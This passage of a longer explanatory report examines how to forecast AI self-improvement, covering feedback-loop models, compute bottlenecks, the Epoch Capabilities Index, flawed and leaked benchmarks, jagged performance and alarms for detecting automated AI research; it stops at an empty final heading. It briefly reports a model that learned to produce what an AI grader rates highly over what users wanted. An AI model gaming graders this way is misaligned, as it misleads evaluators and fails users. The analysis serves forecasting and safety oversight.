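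Amdahl's law is too pessimistic if researchers can change how they work. Someone with a great many cheap experiments can afford to think less carefully about which ones to run. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and rises as substitution gets easier. In Tadepalli's model, with an elasticity *e* below 1, the most that unlimited AI labour can multiply research is

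(1−*s*)^(−1/(1−*e*)).

With 80% of tasks automated and *e* at 0, this gives the same ceiling of 5. With *e* at Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, the ceiling is about 62. The baseline comes from an existing model of AI and the economy, and Tadepalli treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. So someone who knew exactly how much of the work AI could do still wouldn't know whether the work left to people capped research at 5 times its old rate or at more than 60 times.

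Tadepalli also separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (how much of that work AI can do with a given amount of computing). Simpler models merge the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to grow fast enough. If only efficiency grows, research still has to wait for humans to do their share of the tasks, and if only capability grows, the same chips are spread over more tasks.

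The central estimates are 3.45 for the returns on capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and the threshold for each is 1. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both values passed the threshold in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to support one. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Learning the exact growth rate of time horizons, METR's measure of task length, would remove about 0%.

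That last number is striking, because time horizons are among the most closely watched measures of AI progress. Part of the reason is that capability's returns exceed 1 in 85% of the model's draws, whatever the exact trend. But the model gets this result by assuming that an AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Ragged progress contradicts that assumption, and the simulation doesn't allow for it being wrong. If short tasks that depend on judgement stay out of reach, capability could still be the bottleneck.

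### Two versions of the critical point

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, condenses the loop into one number,

R = χa/σ.

The gain *a* is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if the developer could use all of it. *χ* (chi) is the fraction that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and *σ* (sigma) is how much harder the next improvement is to find as a result of this one. Extra gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

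For example, suppose an advance in AI could make research 10% more productive but also makes the next advance 5% harder. If 60% of the productivity benefit reaches the next system, R is 0.6 × 10/5 = 1.2. If slow review or failed experiments reduce that share to 40%, R is 0.8. Two companies with the same model and benchmark scores could therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold. R can also exceed 1 for several companies together when it is below 1 for each alone. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 and each gains a further 0.4 from the other's advances, R for the pair is 1.1.

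Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI has passed the critical point. More money and staff speed up the discovery of improvements but also use up the easy ideas faster, so progress can be fast with R below 1. Progress can also be slow with R above 1. For example, if R is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, an extra gain can grow by at most a fifth per cycle and would need almost two years to double, which would look like ordinary good progress on a chart of benchmark scores.

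Burtsev doesn't estimate R for any real company. In the paper's simulations, AI reaches an illustrative human level after 24 years with no feedback, 13 with moderate feedback and 4.5 with strong feedback. No direct measurements of feedback strength exist, so Burtsev chose these values to show different kinds of behaviour. The results show how much the timing depends on feedback strength, but not which case is likely.

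Cunningham and colleagues go further and attempt an estimate. They work with elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another causes. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

- **Return to research:** how much more efficient AI software becomes as research effort grows. They set this at 1, since both have been growing roughly threefold a year.
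- **Capability from efficiency:** how much more capable AI becomes as its software gets more efficient. They put this at about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- **Research from capability:** how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable. They have almost no evidence for this one.

So they instead calculate how large the third number would have to be. It would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

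To see how close the real figure is, they take the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview and spread it over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

This calculation is useful, but its conclusion is easily reversed. One estimate they cite is that efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. With research effort unchanged, the return to research would then be about 2.1, and the requirement would fall to about 7% per point, below their 9%. The average could also hide a recent jump. If the second of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came within the last four points, the recent rate would be about 19% per point.

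Other corrections would lower the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point. Uplift for staff also overstates how much research as a whole speeds up. By their numbers, taken at face value, the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs, whereas Ramez Naam, in the estimate described in the previous section, thought it was five to ten times too weak. Chan and colleagues write that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite an earlier version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so this is not a separate measurement.

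### Computing power and time

AI can write code for a thousand experiments, but a company still needs chips to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. If more thinking can do little to replace experiments, adding millions of automated researchers would mostly leave more experiments waiting for chips.

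The main dispute is whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion, according to Chan and colleagues. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better AI might find ways to extrapolate more. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. Forethought's simulation holds computing for experiments constant, and Tadepalli's model leaves it out, so Tadepalli's 49% doesn't account for this bottleneck.

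Training runs raise a similar problem, because past software improvements have helped large runs more than small ones. This could mean that new algorithms only help as companies add computing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing used for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, a better algorithm adds nothing until the company trains with more computing. The paper also suggests a less restrictive explanation, that companies may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to keep buying chips, and might find different ones if the supply stopped growing.

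The loop also takes time. In Forethought's paper, Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity by a particular date, even in theory, unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. If each round takes six months, the gains can get larger every time, but only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Frontier training runs can currently take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an already trained model, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

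### What benchmarks leave out

Returns to research depend on how many good ideas remain. The need for computing depends on which experiments give reliable results, and the share of work not yet automated depends on everything a company's researchers do, including work nobody has turned into a test. A model's score on a fixed set of tasks does not measure any of these factors. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, similarly finds it unclear how far success at mathematics and programming challenges shows that AI could build a much better successor on its own.

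Companies could measure some of these things, and to some extent already do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. But it published only the totals, which Tadepalli couldn't use to estimate how hard the remaining tasks are. Estimates of efficiency growth have become less certain since 2024 because outsiders know little about how much computing power went into newer models.

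Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI as a researcher. They found no public data on the last of these. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

One proposal for measuring the computing bottleneck is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. This would be expensive, and it would be much cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, a large automated workforce would probably not help much either until the company had more chips.

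## How far benchmark scores move together, and how precisely they can place a threshold

Outsiders rarely learn how an AI company divides its computing power, but they can look up thousands of benchmark scores. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, the scores share a common factor, and a single number such as the ECI can summarise a model's results. The index fits most scores fairly well, but even on generous assumptions, its date for crossing a threshold could be off by most of a year.

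### How the index works

Many pairs of models have no useful benchmark in common. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a recent model would get nearly everything right on the easy tests that were hard for GPT-2. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares such pairs indirectly, through models of intermediate ability. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, B's two results link A to C. Exam boards use the same method to compare students who took different exams.

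The method assumes that each model has one capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C*−*D*))).

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise in score takes about 13 points. A steeper benchmark is better at separating models of similar capability, but only within a narrower range.

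A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the number they would have if every model had taken every benchmark. They gave the program no release dates or information about computing power. The capability of the best models still rose in a nearly straight line over time, so they didn't build that trend into the method.

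The current version of the index also gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of ability. Epoch AI sets the arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other values can shift a little whenever new results come in.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5 in a table from Epoch AI, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. In September, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* had earlier estimated 15.5 points a year, with an interval from 13 to 18. Models that don't reason this way improved by 6 points a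 year.

At 14 points a year, the interval around Claude Fable 5's score covers about five and a half months of progress. The interval reflects only uncertainty in the index and doesn't include uncertainty about what a score means for danger.

### One common factor and "Claudiness"

Ho and colleagues tested how well a single capability estimate for each model predicts its benchmark scores. On average, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.71) for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures are somewhat inflated because the method had already used the same scores to estimate capability. They are still good evidence that AI abilities have some common factor.

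However, the factor may not be a single ability. Later models have generally had more computing power, more data and better training, which raises nearly all their scores. Children's height and vocabulary also rise together for years, but height doesn't reliably show which of two ten-year-olds has the larger vocabulary. Similarly, a common factor found across several years of releases could be a poor guide to which of two models released in the same month is better at research.

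Greg Burnham looked for further factors in much the same data, in an analysis that Ho and colleagues cite. He used principal components analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation. Two components explained most of the variance. The main one was roughly what the ECI measures. Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

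Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its capability on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software engineering test described earlier, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The companies seem to be optimising for somewhat different things.

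This makes the index harder to use for tracking progress toward self-improvement, because coding is a large part of AI research and a large part of what the index leaves out. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 58.6%. In Epoch AI's table, the two models are less than one point apart. The coding test would therefore suggest that Claude Fable 5 is much closer to self-improvement than GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference the index would barely show.

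Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model can have a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. These narrower indices may be better for assessing particular dangers, but they rest on less data, and a model needs scores on only two benchmarks in a field to receive one.

### From a correlation to a date

Ho and colleagues also tested the index against METR's time horizons, which were outside their own data. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had measured and used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. The R² was 0.85, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. For single benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. Combining benchmarks improves the predictions, although time horizons are also test results.

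Suppose the index has a correlation of 0.9 with real capability, meaning whatever would let a system run its own research or kill on a large scale. This is an optimistic assumption. Nobody has measured that correlation, because there is no separate measure of real capability to compare with the index.

When two quantities have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error in predicting one from the other is still √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44 standard deviations. Two models with the same index value could easily differ in real capability by half a standard deviation.

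The problem is worse among the best models, because their scores are closer together. Epoch AI's table includes about 225 models released between February 2023 and early August 2026, and by a rough calculation their scores have a standard deviation of 21 points. For the models released in 2026 it is a little over 5, about a quarter as much. The error doesn't shrink along with the spread. Differences in the index now account for only 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 standard deviations of real capability, while the error is still 0.44. The correlation within this group is therefore

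0.225 / √(0.225² + 0.44²) ≈ 0.46.

Based on the squared correlations, the index explains 81% of the differences in real capability across all models, but only about 21% among the recent ones. The index can be used to reliably distinguish GPT-4 from Claude Fable 5. But a company or regulator would need to know which of this year's models is closest to a threshold, and the index is much less useful for that.

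With a standard deviation of 21 index points, an error of 0.44 standard deviations is about 9 points. If someone can place a threshold to within 10 points and scores rise by 15 points a year, they can date it to within 8 months in either direction, a window of 16 months. That window covers 20 points, the distance from OpenAI's o1 to Claude Fable 5, and ten other models set a new record between those two. If progress became twice as fast, the window would shrink to 8 months, but everyone would also have half as long to react.

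If errors follow a bell curve, they would exceed 10 points more than a quarter of the time. A window of this size could help a government decide whether a law is urgent, but a company couldn't use it to determine whether its next model will cross the threshold. The window is also far longer than the waiting periods Amodei proposed.

Nobody knows how much real capability is dangerous, so the uncertainty about a real threshold is larger than 8 months. Correlations between the index and other tests cannot show how much larger.

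Uncertainty also increases when researchers use the index to estimate quantities in models of self-improvement. Ho and colleagues used it to estimate how fast software efficiency grows. They measured how much capability rose with computing power within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained in one consistent way, and attributed the frontier gains that computing power couldn't explain to better algorithms. Their central estimate was that the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the range extended from no fall to a 50-fold fall.

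With research staff growing 2.4-fold a year and efficiency growing sixfold, the returns to research, *r*, are about 2, above the threshold of 1. The low and high ends of the range for efficiency growth give 0 and about 4.5, so the estimate can't show whether *r* is above or below the threshold.

### Scores without a natural unit

A more basic objection is that benchmark scores have no fixed unit. A score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right, so it depends on which tasks the designer picked. If 60 of 300 problems depend on one skill, learning it raises a model's score by 20 percentage points, but if only three do, the same advance raises the score by one point. A model that solves half of a mathematics benchmark isn't halfway to automating mathematics, and a sudden jump in scores doesn't necessarily mean that progress has sped up.

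The index reduces this problem by estimating difficulty from the results, but doesn't remove it. By the formula above, each extra index point multiplies a model's odds of success by about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI. Index points measure test performance, and research ability or danger may follow quite a different scale. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double the weight of its questions.

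Epoch AI accepts that the slope of its index has no absolute meaning but maintains that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. Critics of such scales reject that too, because a line that is straight on one scale can curve on another. For example, when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If the index rose 15 points a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two. The index would gain the same amount each year, while the horizon would gain 7 hours and then 56. Whether AI is "accelerating" depends on which measure matters for the danger in question.

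This objection does not affect the ranking of models, which stays the same however the scale is stretched, or statements such as "this model matches the best one of eight months ago". A change of pace is more believable if it appears around the same date on different measures. Ho and colleagues found that growth in their index sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. METR's researchers saw a possible speed-up by a factor of 1.75 that year, with the doubling time of their time horizon falling from 7 months to 4. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* extends this approach to four measures, including the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index built from individual mathematics problems.

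This reply is good but incomplete, because the measures are not independent. Many of them test mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and companies train heavily on these subjects for the same reason. People also write new benchmarks to separate the current leading models. A better training method for checkable problems could therefore speed up progress on all the measures at once while leaving other abilities much as they were.

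Progress probably sped up in 2024, at least in the skills that benchmarks test, but the size of the change is less certain. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that even within Anthropic's version of the index, the speedup was 1.86-fold or 2.00-fold depending on which model was used as the breakpoint.

### Flawed questions and leaked answers

Benchmarks also contain mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

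The formula behind the index shows how much such flaws can matter. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the formula would place that model about 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it really is. Leaked answers have a smaller effect in the middle of the range. A model that would have scored 50%, but had memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions, would score 55%. That difference equals 1 index point on ARC-AGI and 2.5 on WeirdML, or up to about two months of progress. The errors would add up if a developer tuned its model to many benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others.

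Readers can't always tell which model produced a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards interfered with independent tests of Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any prompt that the safeguards flagged, and evaluators had to search the logs to find out when this had happened. Evaluators who used Anthropic's API got a refusal instead, which they could count as a failure or send to Opus 4.8 themselves. Published scores can also change. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI revised several of its scores for GPT-6 Astra after announcing the model.

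Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, so it depends less on companies' figures. This helps with selective reporting, but not with faulty questions, which affect the results no matter who runs the test.

### An alarm for automated research

Ho and colleagues tested how soon the index would reveal a specific threat, a sudden speedup caused by AI automating AI research. They simulated model capabilities that abruptly started to improve two, four or eight times as fast while benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady rate. They then gave their method only the simulated scores and checked when it detected the speedup.

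With a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling within two or three months if every model sped up, and took longer if only a quarter of them did. Noise made the biggest difference. Raising it from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long.

The method often raises false alarms. When nothing had sped up in the simulation, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If a real acceleration occurred in one period out of ten and the method detected every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct, since 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38) ≈ 0.23. Ho and colleagues recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation, combined with other evidence.

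Detecting a speedup would not show what caused it either. In the real data, progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, just short of the factor of 2 that the researchers required for a detection. Progress over the following year exceeded a forecast based on the earlier trend, and they think reasoning models are the likely reason. A new training method of that kind can speed up progress without AI running its own research.

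This is still a better use of the index than trying to predict a date, because detecting that faster progress has started doesn't require knowing where the threshold is. But by then there may not be much time left. In Christiano's example of accelerating research, the second doubling of speed comes six months after the first, so an alarm that takes three months to sound would use up half of that time. The delay would be longer if the faster progress began in a company's unreleased models, because their scores would not yet be in the index.

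## How uneven AI performance is across tasks

Two models with the same index value can have different strengths, as Claude and Gemini models do in coding and vision. The differences between AI systems and people are larger and harder to predict. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. Yet on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field.

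We can assume that an olympiad medallist can tell the time, but inferring one skill from another often fails with AI. An average score can therefore overstate or understate how close AI is to becoming self-improving or lethal. An AI with a high average may still lack one of the many skills needed to run an AI research programme, and an AI with a low average may have a single skill that is enough to do serious harm.

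### Measuring raggedness

People's abilities are uneven too, so checking whether a model's scores differ from task to task isn't enough. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose measuring each ability against human performance. A model whose strengths and weaknesses match people's counts as smooth.

The method starts with a list of abilities. These can be mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, or the jobs that people actually give to AI. For each task, the evaluator calculates

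z = (x − μ)/σ,

where *x* is the model's score, *μ* is the human average and *σ* is the standard deviation of the human scores. A *z* of 1 therefore means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person in the comparison group. The worked example caps *z* at 3 in either direction, so that one extraordinary result can't swamp the others. The list of *z* values is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index, *J*. A model that is equally far ahead of people on every task, or equally far behind, has a *J* of 0.

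Morris and colleagues illustrate this unevenness with a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the contest, above the human average of 6.24 (standard deviation 3.5). On the puzzles it scored 41%, below the human average of 64.2% (standard deviation 22.8 points).

| Model | *z*, mathematics | *z*, visual puzzles | Average *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
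| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and more even across them, because its puzzle score rose to 75% while its mathematics score had little room to rise. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues give these numbers only to explain the method.

*J* also depends heavily on which humans the model is compared with. The mathematics comparison uses experts. Against ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro might well reach the cap of 3, which would raise its *J* from 1.5 to 2.0 with no change in the model. The cap also means the index can't show how extreme a superhuman skill is, which matters for judging danger. A model ten standard deviations above people at some task gets the same 3 as a model barely above the cap.

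### Gaps that closed

Some well-known weaknesses didn't last. In 2020, GPT-3 handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, and mathematics is now one of AI's strongest subjects. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate an ordinary computer using its screen, mouse and keyboard. The AI Index reports that the best score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. Over 2025, the best result on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100%, though that benchmark has the faulty tests described earlier.

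Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. Models play small, unfamiliar games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

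That last score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long task. Because the model was the same, more than a third of the benchmark depended on the software around it. Morris and colleagues recommend measuring jaggedness both for a model alone and for the whole system with its tools, and Astra's two scores are good evidence for doing so. The scores also somewhat support Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that AI could improve abruptly once it gained better memory, although succeeding at small games is very different from running a research programme.

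### Gaps that remain

Robots complete 89.4% of tasks in RLBench, a software simulation, but only 12% of real household tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. If horizons double every four months, visual computer use would take about 21 months to reach the horizons measured for software and reasoning if the gap is 40-fold, and about 27 months if it is 100-fold.

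Self-driving improved more slowly. The time horizon of Tesla's system grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling roughly every 20 months. The horizon for software tasks could double five times in that period, so the gap between the two was widening. Even so, METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

The most important remaining gap for self-improvement is judgement. METR tried to measure it in an update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. In another task, models scored philosophical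 arguments and did worse than people. METR also found in the update that models were still making exponential progress on tasks with checkable answers.

Judgement improved too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This seems at odds with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps the bar is competent work, and METR needs more than competence before it will spend months running an evaluation. It would help to know how many of a typical human researcher's proposals METR would use, since most research ideas come to nothing.

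Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update is also limited by having only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. METR's Matt Putz said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

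Models can lack originality even when a program can check the result. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, six models started from a version that people had already optimised heavily. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original, though he praised one clever optimisation from GPT-5.5.

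Performance is also uneven within the daily work of an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working on their own, succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models for users.

### Why progress is uneven

The most common explanation for this unevenness is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This is easy when a program can do the scoring, as it can for mathematics with known answers or code with tests. A developer can't easily give a model many attempts at choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to see how each choice turned out, and experts may still disagree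 about whether it was a good one.

The results fit this explanation, since coding and mathematics have improved quickly while judgement has lagged. Models also behave as though training had taught them to satisfy a grader. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says most feedback on the model was negative.

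However, the need for checkable answers affects benchmarks as well as training. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its earlier tasks differ from real work. The first is automatic scoring, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements. Few of the tasks punish mistakes, and none involves other agents. If researchers mostly test what a program can score, they will mostly find progress there, whether or not models have improved at other tasks. The judgement tasks in METR's update are valuable because they avoid this problem, but there are few of them.

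Morris and colleagues think reinforcement learning on checkable rewards may make models more jagged, but they did not test this. A direct test would train copies of one model with and without checkable rewards and compare their jaggedness profiles. Morris and colleagues suggest, for similar reasons, that developers calculate jaggedness at several stages of training.

Training data is another likely cause. Claude and Gemini models have different strengths even though their developers use broadly similar methods, which suggests that each company's choice of training data affects what its models do well. Morris and colleagues think more varied data might make a model's performance more even. Household robots may also perform poorly partly because they lack data, since the internet contains far more text than records of people folding laundry. But Stanford HAI stresses that homes are less predictable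 than laboratories, which would be a problem for robots even with plenty of data.

A lack of checkable rewards can't explain why models are bad at reading clocks, because a short program could draw a million clock faces and mark every answer. Models are probably bad at it because of how they process images, or because no developer cared enough to train them on clocks, and either could change quickly. Research judgement is much harder to improve because there is no easy, reliable way to score it. A list of things AI can't do therefore isn't much use for forecasting unless it separates the weaknesses developers have ignored from the ones they have tried and failed to fix.

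Some of the unevenness comes from how people judge difficulty. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation while perception takes a great deal, although people find perception effortless. In a 2023 study of knowledge workers, cited by Morris and colleagues, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that how hard a task seemed to people did not indicate whether AI could do it. OpenAI found that in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with how often a model succeeded, even though price should roughly reflect how long the job takes an engineer.

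This explains our surprise at uneven performance better than it explains the unevenness, since it doesn't predict which tasks a model will fail. It does weaken the common assumption that a system that can do something very hard can also do everything easier.

### Whose tasks are in the average

When performance is uneven, an average score depends on which tasks the evaluator includes. METR (2026) saw this when it enlarged its set of time-horizon tasks from 170 to 228 and revised or removed some of the old ones. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for an old version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most of the change came from the new mix of tasks and from random variation between runs. GPT-5's new estimate was within METR's earlier error range of 68 to 281 minutes, but GPT-4's was slightly below its earlier range of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

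In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) models how uneven performance affects organisations that choose an AI system by its benchmark score. Each organisation has its own mix of tasks, which differs from the benchmark's. Gans shows that a system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the tasks the organisation does most are the ones the system handles worst. Anyone who knows both the mix of tasks and the error rates can therefore predict the shortfall.

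A simplified version takes one line of arithmetic. Let *b* be the share of each kind of task in the benchmark, *w* its share in the organisation's work, and *l* the system's error rate on it. The extra error in use is

Σ (w − b) × l.

Suppose a system makes errors on 5% of routine tasks and 80% of judgement tasks. Its overall error rate would be 20% on a benchmark where 80% of the tasks are routine and the rest need judgement. The same system would have an error rate of 42.5% in a workplace where half the tasks need judgement, and 5% in one where all the tasks are routine.

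Gans draws conclusions about when to introduce a system, when to check its output and where to spend money on making it more reliable. He also recommends that AI companies publish results for each category of task, so that users can weight the categories themselves. These results would also help outsiders judge how close a company is to automating its research, but Anthropic has published only totals for its own research.

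Simple weighting works when each task has value on its own. An insurer that automates 80% of its claims saves money on those claims even if the system fails on the rest. Simple weighting works less well for a threshold that requires several skills together.

### When every skill is needed

Suppose a research project takes five skills and fails if any one of them fails. A model succeeds 95% of the time at four of them and 20% of the time at the fifth. Its average is 80%. If the failures are independent, its chance of completing the project is

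0.95⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.16.

If a new version raises the weak skill to 90%, the average rises from 80% to 94%, while the chance of completing the project rises from 16% to 73%. If the developer instead raises the four strong skills to 99% and leaves the weak one unchanged, the average rises to 83%, but the chance of success rises to only 19%.

OpenAI's figures of 79%, 35% and 25%, a rough real-world example, average about 46%. If failures were independent, an agent that had to do one typical task of each kind without help would complete all three only about 7% of the time. In real projects, OpenAI's researchers step in when agents fail, so the work continues and the company can benefit from agents long before they can work alone.

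Independence is a strong assumption, and repeated attempts can matter even more. A model that succeeds at a step 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). If it can recognise the successful try, its chance of completing the five-skill project rises to about 73%, almost the same as if the weak skill were raised to 90%. So when a step's result can be checked, a company can make up for a weak skill by spending more on computing. That doesn't work for judgement, because a model that can't tell a good research question from a bad one can't pick the best of its ten suggestions.

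### When one skill is enough

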